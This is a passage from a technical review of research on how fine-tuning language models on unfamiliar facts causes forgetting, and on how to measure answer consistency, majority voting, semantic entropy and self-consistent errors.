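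The regression alone can't show that the new facts caused the drop, because the model also fits more Unknown examples the longer it trains. Removing the Unknown examples was a better test. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them were clearly more accurate than those trained with them, and almost as accurate as they had been at the early stopping point. Long training therefore did little harm by itself, and the Unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them.

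The effect was largest when the training set contained only Unknown facts. At the early stop, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but after 50 epochs it answered only 55.8%. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts fell from 98.7% to 98.4%. Both models had learned their training answers perfectly, so a developer who checked only the fit to the training data would have considered both runs successful.

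### Stopping early doesn't always help

Gekhman and colleagues suggest early stopping, which these results seem to support, but they tested only one model. Later work on other models gives reasons to doubt that a short run is always safe. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models for just one epoch. When they trained Llama-3-8B on facts it had never completed correctly, its accuracy was about nine points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240.

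Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The timing may be different in a general-purpose model, since this one was small and had seen only biographies. The point at which a model starts to forget old facts seems to depend on the set-up, which is a reason to measure it in each run.

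### Tracking three accuracies at once

A single test score mixes the model's progress in learning the task format with its loss of old facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these effects by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and dividing them into three groups: 8,000 known facts used for training, 8,000 unknown facts used for training, and further known facts of the same types that were held back.

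Accuracy on the known facts in the training set shows whether the model has learned the task, since it already knew those facts. Accuracy on the unknown facts in the training set shows whether it is learning new ones, and accuracy on held-out known facts shows what it has forgotten.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. During the first epoch or two, it learned the question format, and accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once it had learned them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. The same pattern appeared in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose held-out accuracy ended at 85–86% with unknown facts in the training data and 95–97% without them.

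At the end of the standard run, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 99.0% of the known facts and 94.6% of the unknown facts it was trained on. Only its accuracy on held-out known facts, 78.0%, indicated a problem.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the same model, standard SFT lowered accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from roughly 16% to 4–5% when the training data contained no new facts, but only to about 14% when it did. Leaving out new facts therefore protects accuracy on facts the model knows well, but may reduce it on facts the model barely knows. A held-out set of only HighlyKnown facts would miss both effects.

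### Why learning one fact damages another

A behavioural explanation is that the model may learn to guess, because SFT trains it to answer every question, including those it has no means of answering. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, show how guessing can lower the loss. A model that can't learn the individual answers to its unfamiliar examples can still learn how often each answer occurs among them and guess accordingly.

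In one experiment, the training data consisted of four-option questions, and the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model's predictions came to 50% B and 50% C. A model that starts by giving each option a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on the unfamiliar questions. Learning to split its probability between B and C halves that loss to 0.69, even though the model still can't answer any of them.

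Two other explanations concern how the model stores facts. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones, or new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues compared the three explanations by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both conditions.

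Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points when the model was trained on a million places with name-like names, but by 0–4 points when the places had random identifiers, however many facts the model learned. Both conditions train the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places and add the same number of facts, so neither guessing nor limited capacity readily explains the difference. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like name with parts of identifiers. With 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for name-like names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced and 2.1 for identifiers.

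They account for this by treating the model as an associative memory, in which each subject x has a vector k_x (its key) and each answer y has a vector u_y. One training step on a new subject x_j with answer a_j changes the score of answer y for an old subject x_h by

$$\delta_y(x_h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū_j is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first inner product determines which answers the step favours and how strongly. The second measures how similar the two subjects' keys are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. If enough of these changes add up to exceed the lead that "Italy" had, the model forgets where Milan is. An identifier's key has much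 less in common with Milan's, so the same lesson does little damage.

The derivation assumes that keys don't change during training, but Kaplan and colleagues found in the same paper that the representations of held-out places shifted, and shifted more when the new names were name-like. So they use the model only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

Interference is probably not the only cause. Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven types of question that were absent from their training data, such as who founded an organisation, and found that learning Unknown facts lowered accuracy on those too. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. The effect was less than half as large as on the trained question types, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. The identifier experiment used a single question type, so it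 can't rule out that guessing contributed. The two explanations also concern partly different errors, since Kang and colleagues' result is about questions the model never knew how to answer, while the experiment with invented places tested facts it did know.

### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that gives a wrong answer may still retain the fact. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. The researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Because the retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions, it couldn't restore them if the model had lost those facts. They concluded that the model had kept most of its knowledge but could no longer apply it to the old task.

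Ye and colleagues recovered lost accuracy without retraining. They took a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on 1,920 facts it hadn't known and restored the original values of the 20% of its weights that had changed most. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 45.0% to 54.8%, so at least some of the old knowledge must have remained in the model. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at one moment in training can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. A wrong answer misleads an employee equally in both cases, but hidden knowledge is much cheaper for the company to restore.

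### Training methods that preserve old facts

If the model doesn't need new facts, the simplest remedy is to prevent it from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezing the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. This worked well in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in the two larger models they had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers.

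Self-distillation allows the model to learn new facts while holding its other predictions in place. The researchers first trained for one epoch on known facts, so that the model learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained on all the facts with a combined loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much this counts. These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

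| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard SFT, no new facts in the data | Not applicable | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Standard SFT and self-distillation taught the model almost the same share of the new facts but differed by nearly 13 points on the old ones. A developer choosing between them by how well they fit the training answers would have no reason to prefer self-distillation and might even choose standard SFT.

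Another option is to replace the answer to every Unknown training question with "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues did. The model's accuracy on the test questions it answered was then 61.8% both at the early stop and after 50 epochs, so the decline disappeared. But at the early stop it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right (61.8% of 58.7%), compared with 43.0% for the model that always answered. It made far fewer mistakes, but it also withheld some answers it would otherwise have got right.

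### A higher preference score with lower factual accuracy

Few companies fine-tune on lists of isolated facts. To test a more ordinary case, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in which facts occur only incidentally. They measured response quality with AlpacaEval, which uses a second language model to compare each response with a reference.

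The share of responses that the judge preferred rose from 38.8% for the starting model to 50.5% after four epochs, but accuracy on held-out known facts fell from 0.820 to 0.795 by the end of the fifth. The preference score alone would not have shown this small drop in accuracy.

The factual decline is less certain than the preference gain. The test had only 229 questions, so the drop is about six questions and could well be chance. Accuracy had peaked at 0.869 after three epochs, and the decline from there was larger, a net loss of about 17 correct answers over the last two epochs. Choosing the best of several noisy measurements may explain some of that gap, but the rise and fall match the pattern in the controlled experiments. With self-distillation, the preference score reached 52.3% and factual accuracy ended at 0.852. Training only the attention layers gave 47.2% and 0.860.

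### Verified training text can make a model less accurate

Checking the company's documents before training on them would remove the outdated "60 days", but it wouldn't make the remaining facts familiar to the model. Every Unknown fact in the experiments above had a correct answer, apart from the invented places.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends this to longer texts. The researchers fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter chat models to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some training sets used human-written reference text, largely from Wikipedia. Others used the model's own writing, with doubtful claims removed by a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The researchers measured the share of claims in new answers that a reference document supported.

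For biographies by Mistral-7B, this share was 29.6% before fine-tuning, 54.9% after training on the reference text and 76.6% after training on the model's own filtered writing. For plot summaries by Llama-2-7B, training on the reference text lowered the share from 47.4% to 25.8%, while training on the model's own filtered writing raised it to 59.2%. When the model's writing was instead filtered against reference documents, the training data was more accurate but the resulting model was usually less accurate.

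Unfamiliar claims are probably the cause. Mistral's score rose from 54.9% to 66.9% when the researchers applied the probe to the Wikipedia biographies and removed true claims that it rejected. The probe doesn't necessarily measure what the model believes, though, because the researchers trained it on labels derived from reference documents.

Much of the improvement over the starting models also came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about ten, and the model declined to write 29% of them, up from 1%. Training on a random selection of the model's own claims, true or not, raised the score to 53.4%. But the training texts in all these comparisons contained similar numbers of claims, so length doesn't explain why training on the model's own filtered writing worked better than training on the reference text.

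### Building the extra test set

When the training data contain new facts, a falling training loss shows that the model is fitting the answers it was given, but not whether it still remembers older facts. In the later epochs of these experiments, the same learning that lowered the loss also made the model forget facts it knew. The company therefore needs a test set of questions that its starting model answered correctly and that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

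To build a test of retained facts, a team can ask the starting model a large pool of questions, several times each with varied prompts, and keep those it always or sometimes answers correctly. The interference results suggest including questions about subjects that resemble the new ones. If the handbook introduces offices and projects with ordinary-sounding names, questions about real places and organisations with similar names are more likely to reveal forgetting than a general quiz.

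The company should also count changes on individual questions. In the earlier example, the share of correct answers on 200 questions rose from 55% to 70%, or from 110 to 140. The model might have gained 30 answers and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 30. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports the two kinds of change separately and corrects for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If a model scores a on questions with k options, the correction estimates the share it truly knows as

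$$a_{\text{true}}=\max\left(\frac{ka-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

A score of 70% with four options thus becomes 60%, because the model would probably have guessed 10% of the answers correctly.

If the starting model is a raw base model, it can also hide forgetting by improving as it learns the question format, as the early rise in the Alpaca experiment suggests. A second fine-tuning run that teaches the same format using only known facts shows how well the model could have done without learning new ones. But a test of facts won't cover everything the model might lose. *CapTrack* (2026) tracked several kinds of ability through fine-tuning on legal and medical data, and found that robustness and default behaviour suffered most.

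## Whether the model gives the same answer when asked again

One answer is weak evidence of what a model will answer next time, so a test of retained facts has to ask each question several times. The variation among those answers also measures the model's consistency. Consistency across samples is how much a fixed model's answers agree when the same question is repeated, and consistency across paraphrases is how much they agree when the question is reworded. Several consistency measures need no answer key, so they are easier to use, but they can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

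### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation between answers comes from sampling. If the company's model gives "30", "60" and "90" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that two employees who ask the travel question get the same answer is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that chance to 0.65.

Rewording a question can also change the answer, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt. "How long do I have to file?" and "What's the deadline for claims?" lead to different probabilities, so even greedy decoding can produce different answers.

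Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes the changes in order to batch size, whereas many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the text can differ too.

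Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a count of distinct texts can greatly overstate how much a model's answers differ on facts. When the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

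A company that uses a model through a provider also has to allow for changes to the model. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests on hosted models once a day for two weeks in August 2026. Accuracy varied enough to change the models' ranking, and the top three often swapped places. One run a day isn't enough to distinguish a changed model from random variation, but the result is a good reason to test a hosted starting model and its fine-tuned version over the same days.

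### Lower temperatures make answers steadier without training

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gave open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine times. These are the shares of consistently answered questions on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question:

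| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

IBM's Granite models show why a base model and its tuned version should be compared at the same decoding settings. At equal temperatures, the instruction-tuned model was 15 to 33 points more consistent than the base model. But the base model at 0.3 was more consistent than the tuned model at 0.7. A developer who ran the base model at 1.0 and the tuned model at 0.3 would report a gain of 67 points, but lowering the base model's temperature to 0.3 would have produced 52 of those points without any tuning.

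More consistent answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the share of questions it answered consistently and correctly from 43% to 58%, but it also raised the share it answered consistently and wrongly from 7% to 22%.

At the lowest temperature, small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) typically answered 50–80% of questions consistently, while three larger models did so for 96–99%. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that the larger models are more likely to have been trained on the benchmark.

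The overall scores varied little despite this instability. The base version of Llama-3-8B averaged 59.0% at a temperature of 0.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the ten repetitions, yet it answered only 53% of the questions consistently. Answers that changed from wrong to right largely offset those that changed from right to wrong, so getting nearly the same benchmark score each time does not show that the answers are stable.

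The nine-out-of-ten rule is also more lenient than it sounds. The researchers equate it with a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time. Such a model would almost always pass, but a model that gives its most common answer only 90% of the time would still pass on 74% of questions.

### Comparing longer answers

With multiple-choice questions, a program only has to check whether two letters match. For longer answers, it needs a similarity function s that scores each pair of answers, usually from 0 to 1. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, define agreement in meaning as the average over all pairs of n answers:

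$$\text{Cons}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s(y_i,y_j)$$

If three employees get "30 days", "thirty days" and "60 days", one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 0.33. The score depends heavily on s.

Measures of word overlap take the least computation. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words across both. "You have 30 days to file a travel claim" and "You have 60 days to file a travel claim" share eight of ten words, so they score 0.80 despite contradicting each other. The first sentence and "Claims are due within 30 days of the trip" agree but share only two of sixteen words, so they score 0.13. In longer answers, the disputed fact takes up a smaller share of the words, and the rest can be phrased in more ways.

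Whether a model counts as consistent can depend on the choice of measure and cut-off. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, repeatedly asked several models cybersecurity interview questions and compared the answers using four measures of surface similarity. With the lowest cut-offs, most models counted as consistent on the factual questions if a pair of answers had to pass one, two or three of the measures, but none did if it had to pass all four. GPT-4o mini scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the two measures that take word order into account, and lower on the two that don't.

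*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures of consistency with people's judgement. The prompts were 50 questions about short stories and 50 messages that real users had typed into chatbots. One of three open models answered each prompt ten times. The study then had 2,976 participants rate, on a six-point scale, how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. At least five people rated each pair.

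Across all pairs, four common measures had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that the measure and the people ranked the pairs identically. The measures did worse on real prompts. For Llama's answers, the correlation of ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, was 0.89 on the story questions and 0.64 on the real prompts. Answers to the real prompts were longer (46 tokens on average, against 19), which may explain part of the drop, but the prompts were also more open-ended. When Wu and colleagues averaged the pairs into one score per prompt, the best methods had correlations of about 0.8. That is good enough to separate prompts with very consistent answers from prompts with very inconsistent ones, but a small improvement after fine-tuning could easily be due to error in the measure.

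Raj and colleagues found a much wider gap between measures. Three volunteers judged whether 100 pairs of answers to reworded questions meant the same. A classifier that checks whether one answer entails the other correlated with their judgements at 0.73, while a version of ROUGE correlated at only 0.26. The larger study may have found a smaller gap because many of its answers were word-for-word repeats (only 756 of the 1,000 were distinct), and identical texts score as similar on any measure. The company's safest approach is probably to extract the number of days from each answer and compare only that.

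### Counting repeated successes

If an answer key exists, a tester can measure how steadily the model succeeds. Suppose it gets a question right with probability p. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1−p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=(2p-1)^2$$

The outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues report for agents is the average of this quantity over T tasks, with the observed success rate in place of p:

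$$\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\cdots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times or twice.

Testing a model with only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. If its true consistency is C, a test with K independent runs gives C + (1−C)/K on average. A true value of 0.64 would be measured as about 0.71 with five runs and 0.68 with ten. A company that tests its starting model ten times and its fine-tuned model five times would see a small improvement even if consistency hadn't changed.

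Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the variation they found in those models didn't come from sampling. They note that their results may therefore overestimate the reliability of systems that need a higher temperature to be most accurate.

Another approach is to ask how often the model succeeds on all of k attempts, or on at least one:

$$\text{all }k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^{\,k}\qquad\text{at least one}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

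Requiring success on every run suits a job that has to go right every time, while requiring success on at least one run suits a job where someone can recognise and keep the one good result. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a result by Mehta (2025) in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on eight consecutive runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only 1.7% of tasks all eight times. If it had always solved the same 60% of tasks, the rate would have stayed at 60%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks dependably and others only occasionally.

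### Two models with the same accuracy

Three invented models show how far these measures can diverge. Model A has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Model B is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Model C is always wrong. Assume that attempts are independent and that all wrong answers to a given question are the same.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
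|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that two answers match | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Right on all eight attempts | 43% | 90% | 0% |
| Right on at least one of eight | Over 99.9% | 90% | 0% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 99.1% | 90% | 0% |

An employee who asks one question has a 90% chance of getting a right answer from either A or B. B scores far better on consistency and on answering correctly eight times in a row. But A's mistakes are easier to correct, because the company can ask each question five times and use the most common answer. This doesn't work with B, which repeats the same wrong answer each time, so the company could only send known problem questions to a person, as described earlier.

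If fine-tuning turned A into B, outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 1 and the rate of success on all eight attempts would more than double. Accuracy would stay the same, but accuracy with voting would fall from 99% to 90%. Agreement can't distinguish B's right answers from C's wrong ones here, though it could still be evidence of truth in real models, which is a separate question.

### Rewording the question

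A developer can apply the same ideas to different wordings of a question. Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, compare three averages over N questions, where question i has m_i wordings:

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j c_{ij}\qquad A_{\text{strict}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\min_j c_{ij}\qquad A_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j c_{ij}$$

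If a model answers three of four wordings of a question correctly, its average accuracy on that question is 0.75. Its A_strict, which requires a correct answer to every wording, is 0, and its A_any, which requires only one, is 1. Adding wordings can only lower A_strict and raise A_any, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning has to use the same set of wordings.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with deterministic decoding. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers agreed with the checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs.

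Average accuracy usually stayed within five points of accuracy on the original wording, but individual answers changed much more. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored about 38% by both measures but gave conflicting results across wordings on 30% of the questions. These figures count declining to answer as a separate result, so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. For models that run on a provider's servers, numerical differences may also explain a few of the changes.

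Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, though both still changed some answers. Their results also show a weakness in Rabanser and colleagues' measure of prompt robustness, which divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. If rewording makes twenty right answers wrong and twenty wrong answers right, the ratio is still 1, a perfect score.

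Testing with ordinary paraphrases may miss a model's worst failures. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but lead other models to answer wrongly. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on rewordings of questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQuestions, another set of factual questions, a single rewording caused an error on 9.9% of these questions, and at least one of five rewordings caused an error on 26%. This is a stress test, so real users would probably see fewer errors. The count also depends on a language model's judgement that each rewording meant the same as the original.

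### What fine-tuning does to consistency

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate without making its answers more consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues also tested four medical models and the general models behind them on MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions. At a temperature of 0.7, BioMistral-7B was slightly more accurate than the Mistral model it was based on (32.9% against 31.0%), but it answered only 34% of questions consistently, compared with 58% for Mistral. Two medical models based on Llama 3 were both more accurate than the two general Llama 3 models (73% and 70% against 47% and 57%), but only one of them was more consistent than both general models (89% and 60% against 39% and 70%).

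On the general knowledge test at the same temperature, instruction tuning raised the share of questions that Granite 3.1 8B answered consistently from 28% to 57%. Consistently right answers rose from 24% to 46% of all questions, and consistently wrong ones from 4% to 11%. Most of the added consistency came from right answers, but the company would also have more mistakes that it couldn't catch by asking again.

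Raj and colleagues trained models specifically to be consistent. Their method, Chain of Guidance (CoG), uses a stronger model to produce the training data. GPT-4 rewords a question in four ways, answers each version and shortens the answers to a word or two. It then sees these short answers together with the known correct one and picks the best for each wording. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA questions left out of the training data, using the entailment classifier as the similarity function:

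| Fine-tuning | Agreement in meaning |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.216 |
| LoRA without CoG data | 0.236 |
| LoRA with CoG data | 0.270 |
| All weights, without CoG data | 0.501 |
| All weights, with CoG data | 0.531 |

Raj and colleagues describe their models as more than twice as consistent as the starting models, and the last row supports this. But updating all the weights without CoG data produced 0.285 of the 0.315 gain. The CoG data added only 0.03, about the same as with LoRA. Without the comparison run, a developer could easily have credited the whole gain to CoG.

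Some of the agreement could also come from a more uniform style, so the researchers had people mark answers from the other model, Llama 2 7B Chat. After LoRA training with CoG data, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, and the share of answer pairs in which both answers were right rose from 32.6% to 34.7%. These gains are small, and the check didn't cover the models with all weights updated, where agreement had risen most. Fine-tuning also noticeably lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

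Yu and colleagues provide a clearer picture of what consistency training changes because they report all three paraphrase accuracies. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult rewordings of SimpleQuestions, then tested it on up to eight rewordings of each question. With rewordings written by another model, DeepSeek-V3, the results were:

| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | After | PopQA, before | After |
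|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Right on at least one | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

The improvement carried over to PopQA, a set of factual questions that the training data didn't draw on. The pattern was the same when three other models wrote the rewordings. Yu and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the model to give answers it could already give, however the question was worded.

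That fits most of the change, but not the fall in the last row. Before training, the model answered 36% of SimpleQuestions correctly under some wordings but not others. After training, that share was 18%. About two-thirds of the drop was matched by a rise in questions the model always got right, and one-third by a rise in questions it never got right. Some of the earlier correct answers to questions it now never gets right may have been lucky guesses. Still, the training moved the model some way from A towards B. Its answers are more dependable on average, but a user who doubts an answer and tries another wording is less likely to be corrected.

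## Whether agreement between answers is evidence that they are right

An employee who asks the travel question three times and gets "30 days" each time will trust the answer more than after asking once. There is a good argument for this, because a model that has learned the deadline should keep giving it, while one that is guessing might answer 14, 45, 60 or 90 days, and its guesses will rarely match.

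The strength of this evidence depends on how often wrong answers match. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is either always right or always wrong on a given question, and that two wrong answers to the same question match with probability c. If two answers match, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{1}{c}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

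For a model that is right on 70% of questions, a match raises the chance of a right answer to 98% if c is 0.05, but only to about 74% if c is 0.8. If c is 1, the chance stays at 70%. The outdated handbook could easily bring c close to 1 on the travel question, because it gives the model a specific wrong answer to repeat.

### Majority voting and semantic entropy

Majority voting, often called self-consistency, relies on this argument by returning the most common of several answers. The right answer doesn't need more than half the votes. If it has a probability of 0.3 and ten wrong answers have 0.07 each, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, a large vote will almost always pick that instead, and the chance of being right falls from 30% to almost zero. This happens often on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors,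 and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of graduate-level science problems for one small model and 66% for another.

Semantic entropy uses agreement as a warning signal. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form, with p_g as the share of answers in group g, this is

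$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g$$

Ten answers that all mean "30 days" have an entropy of 0. If six mean "30 days", three "60 days" and one "90 days", the entropy is 0.90. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Like majority voting, the method works only if wrong answers differ from one another.

### Errors that repeat every time

The assumption that answers are right when they agree fails if a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent only if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it.

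They then used AUROC to test how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

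Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors largely by definition. Answers that never vary have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so the method can't rate them as more suspect than right answers. Methods without repeated sampling also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. When the researchers asked Llama whether its own answer was true, AUROC was 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A probe trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.92 and 0.79.

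Larger models still make self-consistent errors, in which they repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

However, a different model can catch many self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For the travel-claim company, an unrelated model is probably a better check than the starting model, which has much the same knowledge and gaps as the fine-tuned one.

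Agreement can mislead even when a model's errors aren't perfectly consistent. Althoubi also describes a study in which Ding drew 50 answers per question and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when its agreement score was above 0.8. That figure is rough because the data came from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version. Reordering the options cut majority-vote accuracy from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

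### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can use the same weights to answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Testing two model sizes on five benchmarks gave ten comparisons, with eight answers per problem.

The study measures how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index. If a problem has n wrong answers, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

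$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

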